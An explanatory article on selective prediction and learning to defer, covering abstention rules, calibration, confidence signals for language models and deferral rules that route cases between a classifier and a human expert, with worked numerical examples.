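# Learning to defer and selective prediction: algorithms that decide which cases a model handles and which go to a person

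## What it means to route cases between a model and a person

Selective prediction and learning to defer are two families of machine learning methods that split work between a classifier and a person. A classifier is a model that assigns each case one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or one of the ten digits. An ordinary classifier labels every case, including those it probably gets wrong. Selective prediction lets the classifier return no label. Learning to defer also considers who will answer instead and how likely that person is to be right on that case.

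The methods suit work with too many cases for people to handle alone and errors too serious to leave the work entirely to a machine. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the example of content moderation on Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out inappropriate posts that are easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest. They also gave the example of chest X-rays. Neural networks can outperform radiologists at detecting pneumonia, but many obstacles prevent full automation, so a possible intermediate step is for a model to handle some of the images and leave the others to a radiologist.

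### One case, from input to answer

Suppose a hospital uses such a system to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". An image $x$ arrives. Its true label $y$, the answer a perfect diagnosis would give, is not yet known. The classifier $h$ gives each of the two labels a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. Its prediction $h(x)$ is the label with the higher score. If the scores are 0.8 for pneumonia and 0.2 for no pneumonia, the classifier predicts pneumonia with a *confidence* of 0.8. Other measures of confidence exist, but *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes this one, the "softmax response", as widely used.

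A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A classifier is not guaranteed to be calibrated. If it gives 1,000 images a confidence of 0.8 and gets only 650 of them right, it is overconfident, and so badly calibrated. The hospital needs calibrated scores to compare the classifier's 0.8 with a radiologist's 85%, but it needs only the order of the scores to pick out the least confident tenth of its images. Ruggieri and Pugnana likewise require only that a good confidence function rank cases by their loss (how wrong the prediction turns out to be).

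The *deferral rule* $r$, which many papers call the rejector, outputs 0 or 1. If $r(x) = 0$, the classifier's label becomes the system's answer. If $r(x) = 1$, the image goes to the *expert*, here a radiologist, whose answer $m$ becomes the system's answer whether or not it is correct.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes three places to put the rule that decides when to defer. The first is in a filter before the classifier, which uses only the input. The filter can catch an image unlike anything in the training data, but it cannot detect when the classifier is uncertain about a familiar-looking one. The second is after the classifier, where the rule can use the classifier's confidence. Engineers can add such a rule to an existing model, but it is only as good as the confidence measure. The third is inside the model itself,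 with "defer" as one more possible output alongside the labels. Training can then adjust prediction and deferral to each other, but the model is harder to design and may need a new learning algorithm.

Wherever the rule sits, it has to work with incomplete information. It doesn't have $m$, because the radiologist has not yet read the image, and it doesn't have other information that the radiologist may have and the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history or the results of further tests. It can only use $x$ to estimate how well radiologists tend to do on images like this one. For this estimate, Mozannar and Sontag assume a training set of triples, each containing an input, its true label, and the expert's answer.

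Two measures then describe how the system did over many cases. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the classifier answers itself. *System accuracy* is the share of all cases with a correct final answer, whoever gave it. The system's error rate, which is one minus its accuracy, is the quantity that Mozannar and Sontag set out to minimise. It is the sum of two probabilities:

$$\text{system error} = \Pr\big(r(x)=0 \text{ and } h(x)\neq y\big) + \Pr\big(r(x)=1 \text{ and } m\neq y\big).$$

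A case adds to the left-hand term if the classifier answered it and was wrong, and to the right-hand term if the expert answered it and was wrong. No case can add to both terms, because either the classifier or the expert answers it, but not both.

Selective prediction uses a narrower measure, the error rate on the covered cases only, which can be much lower than the error rate of the whole system. If a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 images and gets 99% of them right, and the radiologist gets 90% of the other 200 right, the system accuracy is 97.2%. But the 200 images the classifier passed over may well be difficult for everyone. If the radiologist gets only 50% of them right, the system accuracy is 89.2%, even though the classifier's error rate on its 800 images is still 1%.

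### Abstaining, deferring and advising

A model that abstains does so without regard to who handles the case next. In the usual training method, the designer sets the same penalty for every case the model passes on, and the model learns to pass when its expected loss from answering would exceed that penalty. The penalty might represent the price of a human review, but it does not reflect how well the reviewer will do on a particular case.

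In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) changed only that term. In their version, which they named learning to defer, the penalty for handing over a case is the loss that the human decision-maker actually incurs on it. They proved that abstention is the special case in which the person's loss is the same on every case. If that loss is a constant $\alpha$, subtracting $\alpha$ from the fixed penalty and adding the person's loss back in gives the same training objective as before.

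Real people are more accurate on some cases than on others, and Madras and colleagues give a medical example. A model for detecting melanoma does poorly on the kind without pigment, so it passes on any case that might be of that kind. If the doctor who receives those cases does even worse on them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should pass on more cases than its confidence alone would suggest. The same reasoning applies to bias. If a judge is very inaccurate about some group of defendants, it may be better for an uncertain model to answer for that group than to pass those cases to the judge.

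Training can adjust the classifier and the deferral rule but not the human expert, whom Ruggieri and Pugnana describe as already "trained" and possibly inconsistent. Madras and colleagues suggest that, because people's decisions show common trends, a developer could sample decisions from many people rather than one and hope that the result carries over to someone new.

Today, a person often decides every case after seeing the model's output. For example, judges may receive a risk score before a bail hearing, and doctors may use risk scores in intensive care. In *AI, Meet Human*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) call this human overseeing and give the example of a moderator who receives a message with the model's classification and accepts or overrules it. They group abstention and deferral in a separate category because, in those designs, either the model or the person makes each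 decision alone.

That separation matters for two reasons. First, it affects how much work people must do. For 1,000 cases, a model that only advises still requires 1,000 human decisions, whereas a deferring system with 80% coverage requires 200. Second, advice can change how a person decides. A hospital can measure a radiologist's accuracy on images read unaided and use it in a deferral rule. But a radiologist who has just seen "pneumonia, 0.8" may lean on that answer or react against it, so the unaided figure is no longer a reliable guide to their accuracy.

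Abstention is the oldest of these ideas. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, analysed machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques, and gave them a reject output for ambiguous signals. In 1970, then at IBM, he worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters under the best possible rule, which rejects whenever the probability of the most likely character is too low. (Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted both papers.) The 1970 paper mentions people only in passing: a rejected character goes to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". Madras and colleagues (preprint 2017, final version 2018) took the person's errors into account, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag introduced a sound way to train the classifier and deferral rule together. Recent work applies the framework to language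 models, and the expert is no longer always human. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) is about language models and "congested experts" (experts with more cases than they can take at once). In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the expert is a second model. The mathematics hardly changes when the expert is not a person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, consider this a weakness of the field, because most of its methods ignore the messiness of human experts and would work as well with a black-box software service.

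### A thousand cases

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000 cases of three types, and the model and the person perform differently on each type.

| Type | Cases | Model right | Person right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 700 | 98% (686 cases) | 95% (665 cases) |
| B | 200 | 70% (140 cases) | 90% (180 cases) |
| C | 100 | 60% (60 cases) | 55% (55 cases) |
| All | 1,000 | 88.6% (886 cases) | 90.0% (900 cases) |

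Type A is routine work that the model and the person both do well, though the model is slightly better. Type B might be cases that depend on context the model lacks. Type C is hard for both.

If the service had to use only one of them for every case, it would choose the person, who gets 14 more cases right overall. The person gets 40 more right than the model on type B, but 21 fewer on type A and 5 fewer on type C. A combination of the two might therefore do better than either alone, which researchers call *complementarity*. Here that means scoring above 90.0%, the better of the two single scores. Beating the model's 88.6% is not enough, since the service could do that by sending every case to the person.

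Dividing the cases between the model and the person is not enough to beat the better of the two working alone. If a coin toss decides who gets each case, the expected system accuracy is 89.3%, halfway between 88.6% and 90.0%. Any other split that ignores the content of the cases also gives a weighted average of those two figures, which cannot exceed 90.0%. To do better, a router has to send the person a disproportionate share of the cases that the person is more likely than the model to get right. This is possible in the table because the person is more accurate on some types of case and the model is more accurate on others. If the person had been more accurate on all three types, no rule based on type could have improved on giving the person every case.

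The ceiling is harder to work out, because it depends on whether the model and the person fail on the same cases, which the table doesn't show. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe this ceiling with an *oracle* selection function, an imaginary router that picks a correct answer whenever one is available. On type C, the 55 cases the person gets right might all be among the 60 the model gets right, in which case the oracle gets only 60 of the 100. If the model and the person never fail on the same case, the oracle gets all 100.

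The table also oversimplifies the router's job. The router has to infer from the input whether a case is type A, B or C. Somebody has to measure the person's 95%, 90% and 55% accuracies, which requires cases with both a human answer and a trustworthy true label. The table also keeps the person's accuracy constant all day. Mou and colleagues point out that most learning-to-defer systems assume the same, although people's performance shifts with fatigue and other factors. The model's accuracies can change too, since a developer who knows where the person is strong can train the classifier to concentrate on the other cases.

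The most readily available information is the classifier's confidence, which requires no data about the person. If that confidence is well calibrated, it will be lowest on type C, where the model is right only 60% of the time. A rule that sends the least certain cases to the person first will therefore start with these hundred cases, even though the person does worse on them than the model.

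## Declining to answer when the model is unsure

Abstaining requires no information about the person who receives the case, only a price for passing it on. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and an abstention costs $c$, whatever the case. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier's top label is correct. Answering then has an expected cost of $1-p$ and abstaining costs $c$, so the classifier should abstain when

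$$1-p > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1-c.$$

This is Chow's rule, the "best possible rule" of his 1970 paper, with a value given for the cut-off. The rule leads to abstention only if the penalty for abstaining is fairly low. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri point out in *Learning with Rejection* that, with two labels, a random guess has an average loss of 1/2, so there is no gain from abstaining when the penalty is 1/2 or more. If there is no penalty, the classifier may as well abstain on every case.

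In the example of 1,000 cases, the model is right on 98% of type A, 70% of type B and 60% of type C. If its confidence is calibrated and is the same for every case of a given type, then with $c = 0.25$, which sets the cut-off at 0.75, the model answers type A and abstains on types B and C. Its coverage is 70%, and 14 of its 700 answers are wrong, an error rate of 2%. The total loss is 14 for the errors plus 75 for the 300 abstentions, or 89. The loss would have been 114 if the model had answered everything, and 99 if it had abstained on type C alone.

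The 2% is the model's *selective risk*, its error rate on the cases it answers. In the notation used so far, where $r(x)=0$ means that the classifier answers,

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\Pr\big(r(x)=0 \text{ and } h(x)\neq y\big)}{\Pr\big(r(x)=0\big)}.$$

The denominator is the coverage. A different price for abstaining gives a different cut-off, and so a different pair of coverage and selective risk:

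| Cost of abstaining | Types answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | A, B and C | 100% | 114 | 11.4% |
| 0.35 | A and B | 90% | 74 | 8.2% |
| 0.25 | A | 70% | 14 | 2.0% |

A *risk-coverage curve* plots these pairs for every possible cut-off. It helps developers choose a cut-off when the penalty for declining to answer is hard to quantify, as it often is. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting a penalty for disengaging a car's autopilot. A developer can instead use the curve to fix the highest acceptable risk and take as much coverage as it allows, or fix the coverage and take the lowest risk available.

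### Building the rule

The simplest construction puts a threshold on the confidence of a finished classifier. The difficulty is to know what error rate the threshold will give on new cases, because a threshold that looks good on one sample may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method deals with this. The user states the highest acceptable selective risk and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm sorts a labelled sample by confidence and runs a binary search for the threshold with the most coverage that still meets the target. At each step it counts the cases above the threshold, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$. It then solves for the error rate $b$ in

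$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{s},$$

where $s$ is the number of search steps. If the true error rate were $b$, a sample with $k$ errors or fewer would turn up with probability only $\delta/s$, so $b$ serves as an upper bound on the true rate. Dividing $\delta$ by $s$ allows for the fact that each step is another chance to be lucky.

Even 1,000 answers without an error guarantee only an error rate below about 0.94%, given $\delta = 0.001$ and the 13 steps that a sample of 5,000 requires. The method still kept much of its coverage in tests. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv started from a network with 93.5% accuracy and set a limit of 1% error. The classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. When they allowed 5% error, coverage rose to 96%. The guarantee holds for any measure of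 confidence, but a measure that ranks cases badly can leave the bound far from the target.

A network that will answer only 70% of cases does not need to be accurate on the other 30%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) compare this to a student who may skip half the questions in an exam and so studies only the easiest half of the topics. Their network, *SelectiveNet*, learns to predict and to abstain at the same time, for a coverage chosen in advance. It has a shared body and three outputs. The first predicts the label, the second gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether the network answers, and the third also predicts the label but is trained on every case. The training objective for the first two adds the selective risk to a penalty that grows with the square of any shortfall in coverage. Without the third output, the network would focus on a fraction of the training set before it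 had learned useful features, and it would tend to settle on the wrong fraction.

On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet got 0.86% of its answers wrong, compared with 1.05% for a threshold on the softmax response of an ordinary network. That is about 15 fewer errors in 8,000 answers. But the developer has to train a new network for each coverage level, and Hendrickx and colleagues consider such retraining the main disadvantage of learning the classifier and the rejector together.

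The same experiments also showed that coverage can miss its target by several points. A softmax threshold set to pass 75% of the training images passed only 64% of the test images, presumably because the network was more confident on images it had trained on. SelectiveNet, with the same 75% target, passed 80%. The developer can easily correct this by scoring fresh cases and setting the threshold so that a quarter of them fall below it. These cases need no labels, since coverage does not depend on which answers are right.

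Cortes and colleagues had gone further in 2016 and separated the decision to abstain from the classifier's confidence. They learn a classifier and a rejection function together, each from its own family of functions, and assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and $c$ to an abstention. Real classifiers are limited in the forms they can take, and Cortes and colleagues illustrate a simple case in which no confidence threshold works for a limited classifier. Their method gains nothing for a classifier that can take any form, because Chow's rule is already optimal there.

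Suppose a classifier predicts "ill" when a blood measurement is above a cut-off and "healthy" when it is below, and its confidence grows with the distance from the cut-off. Suppose also that very low readings usually mean a faulty device, so patients with such readings are as likely to be ill as healthy. The classifier should reject these cases, but a confidence threshold would reject them last because they lie furthest below the cut-off, where confidence is highest. A separate rejection function can refuse all readings below some level. In experiments, the separate function notably improved on the best confidence-based algorithm of the time.

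### What confidence has to get right

These constructions date from 2016 to 2019. More recent work examines why selective classifiers still fall short of the ideal and when abstaining makes results worse. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure the shortfall against a perfect ordering, which ranks every case the classifier gets right above every case it gets wrong. With that ordering, the example's classifier, which is 88.6% accurate, could answer 88.6% of cases without an error. At 90% coverage, it would make 14 errors instead of 74.

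They trace the gap to five causes. Some cases are too ambiguous for any classifier to settle from the input. The classifier may be too simple for the task, or its confidence may put cases in the wrong order. The sample used to set the threshold may be small. The last cause covers both imperfect training and new data that differ from the old. In the example, if nothing in the input separates the type B cases that the model gets right from those it gets wrong, the whole gap comes from ambiguity, and a better confidence score would not close it.

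Most calibration methods barely change the ordering of cases. Such a method may lower a confidence of 0.9 to 0.8 and one of 0.7 to 0.6, which leaves the first case ahead of the second. The model then answers the same cases at any given coverage, so the selective risk stays the same. *Temperature scaling*, the most common method, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and it can reorder a few cases. Rabanser and Papernot tried it on three networks with CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph set with 100 classes. It consistently improved calibration but hardly changed the gap. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most, because averaging can change which cases come first.

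Poor calibration is still harmful when the cut-off comes straight from Chow's formula. Suppose the example's model is overconfident on type B and reports 0.80 instead of 0.70. With $c = 0.25$, it now answers those 200 cases, and its selective risk rises from 2% to 8.2%. The order of the three types by confidence has not changed, so a threshold set on labelled cases to keep the risk at 2% would still reject type B.

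Abstention helps at every step only if raising the confidence threshold never makes the remaining answers less accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that this holds exactly when no confidence band is more accurate than the cases above it. The condition nearly restates the goal, as Doku acknowledges, but a developer can check it in an afternoon by sorting held-out cases into bands. In one early analysis of advertising data from the company Criteo, a hand-made confidence score failed the check because 9.3% of the sessions in its lowest band led to a purchase or other conversion, compared with 6.9% in the middle band. A simple statistical model fitted to the same features put the bands in the right order.

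A system can pass the check and still not be useful. Doku also sorted 10,000 hospital stays into 12 care pathways, using a model that was right only 35% of the time overall. Accuracy rose with each step up in confidence and reached 93% at a confidence threshold of 0.8, but only 3% of the stays cleared that threshold.

Changes in the data can make a confidence measure rank predictions in the wrong order. Doku's clearest example uses 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens website, with the number of earlier ratings as the measure of confidence. The measure worked for new users, with the typical error falling steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points as the system abstained on up to 25% of its predictions. Doku then trained the system on early ratings and tested it on later ones. The error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 at 10% abstention, then rose to 1.035 at 25%, which was worse than with no abstention.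 Predictions for films with many old ratings counted as safe even if tastes had changed. The differences are small, but the rise means the system was setting aside some of its better predictions. Disagreement among five separately trained models was a better signal in this test and reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with one slight reversal along the way.

Rabanser and Papernot found the same kind of decline with medical images. On a cancer-detection task, the gap to the ideal curve widened and the classifier was confidently wrong more often when the test images came from a different hospital than the training images. A statistical guarantee like the one from 2017 does not apply then, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the sample. A hospital that installs a model trained elsewhere would have to set the threshold again on its own images.

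Another precaution is to reject cases that look unfamiliar, even when the classifier is sure of them. Ruggieri and Pugnana call this novelty rejection, and they distinguish it from ambiguity rejection, which covers cases near the border between two labels. They cite a medical system that makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data. Novelty rejection would miss a film that resembles earlier ones but that its audience now judges differently.

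### Confidence in a language model's answers

A language model answering an open question doesn't choose from a short list of labels, so it has no top-label probability to compare with $1-c$. It does assign a probability to each next word or piece of a word. But the same answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any particular sentence may be tiny even if nearly all the likely sentences mean the same thing. Developers therefore use other signals.

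The method that needs the least computation is *stated confidence*, in which the prompt asks the model to add a number to its answer, such as "80% sure". This takes one call and no access to the model's internals. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, so there is no guarantee that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. As with any other score, a developer has to check it against questions with known answers.

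*Agreement* is the share of answers that match the most common one when a model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words. If a model is asked ten times what year the Brooklyn Bridge opened, and it answers 1883 seven times, 1885 twice and 1878 once, the agreement is 70%. Matching answers are easy to count when they are years or multiple-choice letters, but harder to count when they are sentences, because "It opened in 1883" and "The opening was in May 1883" give the same year without matching word for word.

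*Entropy over meanings*, or semantic entropy, handles this by grouping the answers first. A second model, or the same one, judges whether two answers imply each other, and those that do go into one group. If a share $q_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i.$$

For the bridge, $H$ is about 1.16 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 3.32 if each had a different meaning. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers would give 3.32 even if they all gave the year 1883. The system abstains when $H$ exceeds a threshold, which the developer can set in the ways described earlier.

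Both signals require more computation, since ten answers take about ten times as much as one. They can detect guesses that vary between attempts, but not errors the model makes consistently. For example, a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times, with perfect agreement and zero entropy.

Language models can also abstain by themselves, by replying that they do not know. How often they do so depends partly on what their developers reward. Plain accuracy counts a refusal as an error, so Chow's penalty for abstaining is 1 and a guess can never lower the score. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, instead uses a net score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones equally and gives refusals zero. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains $p-(1-p)$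 on average by answering, so it should answer only when $p$ is above one half.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In the results for early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI figures are not strictly comparable with Google's, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

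A model with a low rate is not necessarily useful, since one that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% together imply that about 59% of its responses were right and 5% were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got more right, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its responses were wrong. If partial answers count as unanswered, Carbon covered about 63% of the questions with a selective risk of 7%, and Fable 5.1 covered about 90% with a selective risk of 24%. Which model is preferable depends on what happens to the questions that Carbon leaves unanswered.

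### Who answers instead

Selective risk does not account for those open questions. Suppose every abstention in the example of 1,000 cases goes to the person. At 90% coverage, the model abstains on the 100 cases of type C. It would have got 60 of them right, and the person gets 55 right. System accuracy drops from 88.6%, the model's accuracy on its own, to 88.1%, even though selective risk improves from 11.4% to 8.2%.

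At 70% coverage, type B also goes to the person, who gets 180 cases right where the model would get 140. System accuracy rises to 92.1%, but the loss on type C remains. The model is less confident on type C than on type B, so any confidence threshold that hands over type B also hands over type C. Better calibration would not help, because the confidences in the example are already exact.

The problem is the constant penalty $c$ for declining to answer, which learning to defer replaces with the person's own loss on each case. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) adds to that loss a penalty for asking the person, which may also vary from case to case. The system cannot know the person's loss in advance, so it has to estimate how likely the person is to be right.

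## Comparing the person's chance of being right with the model's

With that estimate in hand, the best deferral rule follows in a few steps. Many cases may look the same to the model and still have different true labels, so for any input $x$ both the true label $Y$ and the expert's answer $M$ are uncertain. If the classifier answers, the chance of an error is $\Pr(Y\neq h(x)\mid x)$. If the expert answers, it is $\Pr(M\neq Y\mid x)$. The system loss, which is the system error from before, averages these over all inputs:

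$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[(1-r(x))\,\Pr(Y\neq h(x)\mid x)+r(x)\,\Pr(M\neq Y\mid x)\Big].$$

If the classifier and the rule can take any form, the choice at one input does not affect the error at another, so each input has its own best choice. The classifier should give the most likely label, which is right with probability $\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid x)$. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right:

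$$r^*(x)=1 \quad\text{when}\quad \Pr(M=Y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid x).$$

Mozannar and Sontag proved this and used it as the standard a good training method should reach. If each consultation has a cost, the designer subtracts it from the left-hand side. If the left-hand side is $1-c$ for every input, the comparison becomes Chow's rule.

In the example of 1,000 cases, the person is more accurate than the model only on type B, at 90% compared with 70%. The best rule therefore defers the 200 type B cases to the person and leaves types A and C to the model. The system then gets 686 + 180 + 60 = 926 cases right, or 92.6%. Deferring both B and C because the model's confidence was low gave 92.1% and required 300 human reviews instead of 200.

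### Estimating the two probabilities

The direct way to apply the rule is to fit two models: one that predicts the label, and one that predicts whether the expert will be right, trained on past cases that have both an expert answer and a true label. For each new case, the system then compares the first model's probability of being right with the expert's.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tried a version of this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect eye damage from diabetes. The task was to decide whether a patient needed a specialist. A large neural network made the diagnosis. One small network estimated how likely the diagnostic network was to err on each image, and another estimated how likely doctors were to err. The second was trained on disagreement between doctors, as a stand-in for error. They ranked the images by the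 difference between the two estimates and gave the diagnostic network those where its estimated advantage was greatest.

Errors were measured against grades that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. The best division of the images between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%, even though the doctors were the safer choice on only about 5% of images. Part of the gain came from using the doctors' freed time to get additional opinions on the images they kept. Dividing the images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both full automation and doctors working alone, but by less than using the two error estimates did. Ranking images by the true error rates did much better than ranking them by the predicted ones, which suggests that the main limitation was the accuracy of the error estimates.

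The comparison depends on calibrated scores. Raghu and colleagues found that their network's raw output was badly calibrated and not comparable with the doctors' error rates, so they had to convert it first. If the model in the example reported a confidence of 0.92 on type B instead of 0.70, the system would give every case to the model, and its accuracy would fall to 88.6%, below that of the person alone.

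An error in estimating the person's accuracy does harm only when it changes whether the person or the model appears more accurate. The harm is then the true difference between their accuracies. If the second model estimates the person's accuracy on type B at 75% instead of 90%, the system still defers type B and loses nothing. If it estimates their accuracy on type C at 62% instead of 55%, the system defers type C by mistake and loses five correct answers.

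The two-model method reaches the best rule given unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models. When data or model flexibility is limited, the method has a drawback because its classifier learns without regard to the expert's strengths. Joint training can correct this.

### Information the model lacks

A classifier that has learned everything its inputs can tell it may still need a person. Suppose 100 X-rays look alike to the model, and 60 of the patients have pneumonia. No classifier that sees only the image can get more than 60 right, however much data it trains on. A radiologist who sees only the image can't be expected to beat 60 either. In general, if the expert's answer depends on nothing but $x$ and chance,

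$$\Pr(M=Y\mid x)=\sum_y \Pr(M=y\mid x)\,\Pr(Y=y\mid x)\;\le\;\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid x).$$

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the label probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A radiologist who has also read the patient's records might get 85 of the 100 right, in which case the hospital should defer all 100.

There are two reasons to defer. The classifier may be worse than its inputs allow, which more data or a larger model can fix, or the expert may know something that the inputs do not contain. Charusaie and colleagues, who make the same distinction, proved that training the classifier with the expert in mind helps less when the family of classifiers is richer, but they warn that this does not remove the need to defer.

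The router does not see the records either, so it has to learn from past answers which kinds of image the records tend to help with. Mozannar and Sontag identify this as the hard part of the task.

How much information a person has that the model lacks may depend more on the field than on the model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the person and the AI as drawing on a common pool of sources, and measures the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. In this model, the share stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as the AI keeps using the same accessible sources. For example, improving an image classifier doesn't give it the information in the patient's records.

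### How much a router can gain

Two quantities set the limit for any router. Let $\Omega$ be the share of cases that only the person gets right, and $R$ the share that only the model gets right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call them the opportunity and the risk of using the human answer, and in their own tests $\Omega$ was 12.7% for unassisted people paired with one AI model. An oracle router, which picks a right answer whenever there is one, has an accuracy of

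$$\Pr(\text{model right})+\Omega \;=\; \Pr(\text{person right})+R.$$

The oracle therefore beats the model by $\Omega$, the person by $R$, and the better of the two by $\min(\Omega,R)$. If either quantity is zero, one source is right on every case the other gets right, so routing cannot achieve complementarity.

In the example, the person is right on 14 more cases than the model, so $\Omega$ is 1.4 percentage points larger than $R$. Their sizes depend on how far the errors overlap:

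| Overlap of errors within each type | Ω | R | Oracle accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As large as possible | 4.0% | 2.6% | 92.6% |
| What chance would produce | 8.9% | 7.5% | 97.5% |
| None: never both wrong | 11.4% | 10.0% | 100% |

The best rule based on type scores 92.6% in every row. If the person's and the model's errors on type B overlap only by chance, deferral corrects about 54 of the model's errors and replaces about 14 of its right answers with wrong ones, for a net gain of 40. More overlap would lower both figures and less would raise them, but the net gain would stay at 40. The rule achieves all of the oracle's gain over the person in the first row, but only about a third of it in the second. To achieve more, the router would need information in the input that distinguishes the type B cases the person gets right from those the person gets wrong.

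A router can predict more when accuracy varies widely between kinds of case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, illustrate this with two scenarios, each containing two equally common kinds of case. In both scenarios, the person's average loss is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5, where lower loss is better. Suppose a router picks the better source three times out of four.

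| Scenario | Person's loss on each kind | Algorithm's loss on each kind | Combined loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller differences | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Larger differences | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.45 |

The router is equally good in both scenarios, but it beats the algorithm only in the second. In the first, the gain from its right choices is too small to offset the loss from its wrong ones.

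### What two confidence scores cannot guarantee

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no formula for choosing between the person and the model based only on how confident each is can be safe in general, even if both are well calibrated. One such formula would ask the person how sure they are and follow whichever of the two is more confident, without using records of past answers.

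Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Each participant gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and a fixed formula turns these probabilities into a decision. A formula is reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate participant. The theorem shows that every reliable formula always follows the same participant, except when there is a tie or another participant is completely certain. A formula that uses more than one participant's probability outside these exceptions will therefore, in some situations, be less accurate than every participant.

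A small example, adapted from their proof, shows how this happens. A model and a radiologist each give the probability that a patient is ill:

| Scans | Truth | Model | Radiologist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Healthy | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 6 | Ill | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1 | Ill | 1 | 1/3 |

The model and the radiologist are both calibrated. The model gives 3/4 to eight patients, six of whom are ill, and the radiologist gives 1/3 to three patients, one of whom is ill. On the two healthy patients, the model's 3/4 is further from one half than the radiologist's 1/3, so a system that follows the more confident opinion calls both patients ill. The system and the model alone each make two errors, and the radiologist alone makes one. If nine more scans are added with the two roles swapped, the model and the radiologist each make three errors over all 18 scans, and the system makes four. Averaging the two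 probabilities gives the same four errors.

The scores are misleading because a calibrated probability may not stay calibrated once the other opinion is known. Six of the eight patients to whom the model gives 3/4 are ill, as they should be, but of those eight, none to whom the radiologist gives 1/3 is ill. A developer with labelled records of both opinions could find this pattern and avoid every error on these scans.

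Learning to defer uses records of this kind, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires data on how the participants' predictions and the outcomes occur together, unless the problem has some other structure, such as independent errors. The theorem doesn't rule out success in a particular setting, and it doesn't cover every measure of success. Under squared error, for example, averaging the probabilities is never worse than the worst participant. Peng and colleagues also leave open what happens with more than two labels.

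The exception for certainty suggests that, even without such records, it is safe for one participant to make all the decisions and the other to overrule only obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough to overrule, because that figure may be wrong for the cases on which the two disagree.

### Gaps between groups

The best rule minimises total error, but it can leave errors unevenly spread across groups. Suppose types B and C in the example are two groups of patients. With the model alone, accuracy is 70% for the first group and 60% for the second, a gap of 10 points. Under the best rule it is 90% and 60%, a gap of 30 points. The system makes 40 fewer errors and no group is worse off, but only the first group benefits.

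Donahue and colleagues show that, with an imperfect rule, a combined system can do better on average than both the person and the model and still leave at least one group worse off than under the person alone. This could not happen if the system always picked the better source for each kind of case, but they consider that an unrealistic description of how people use algorithmic advice.

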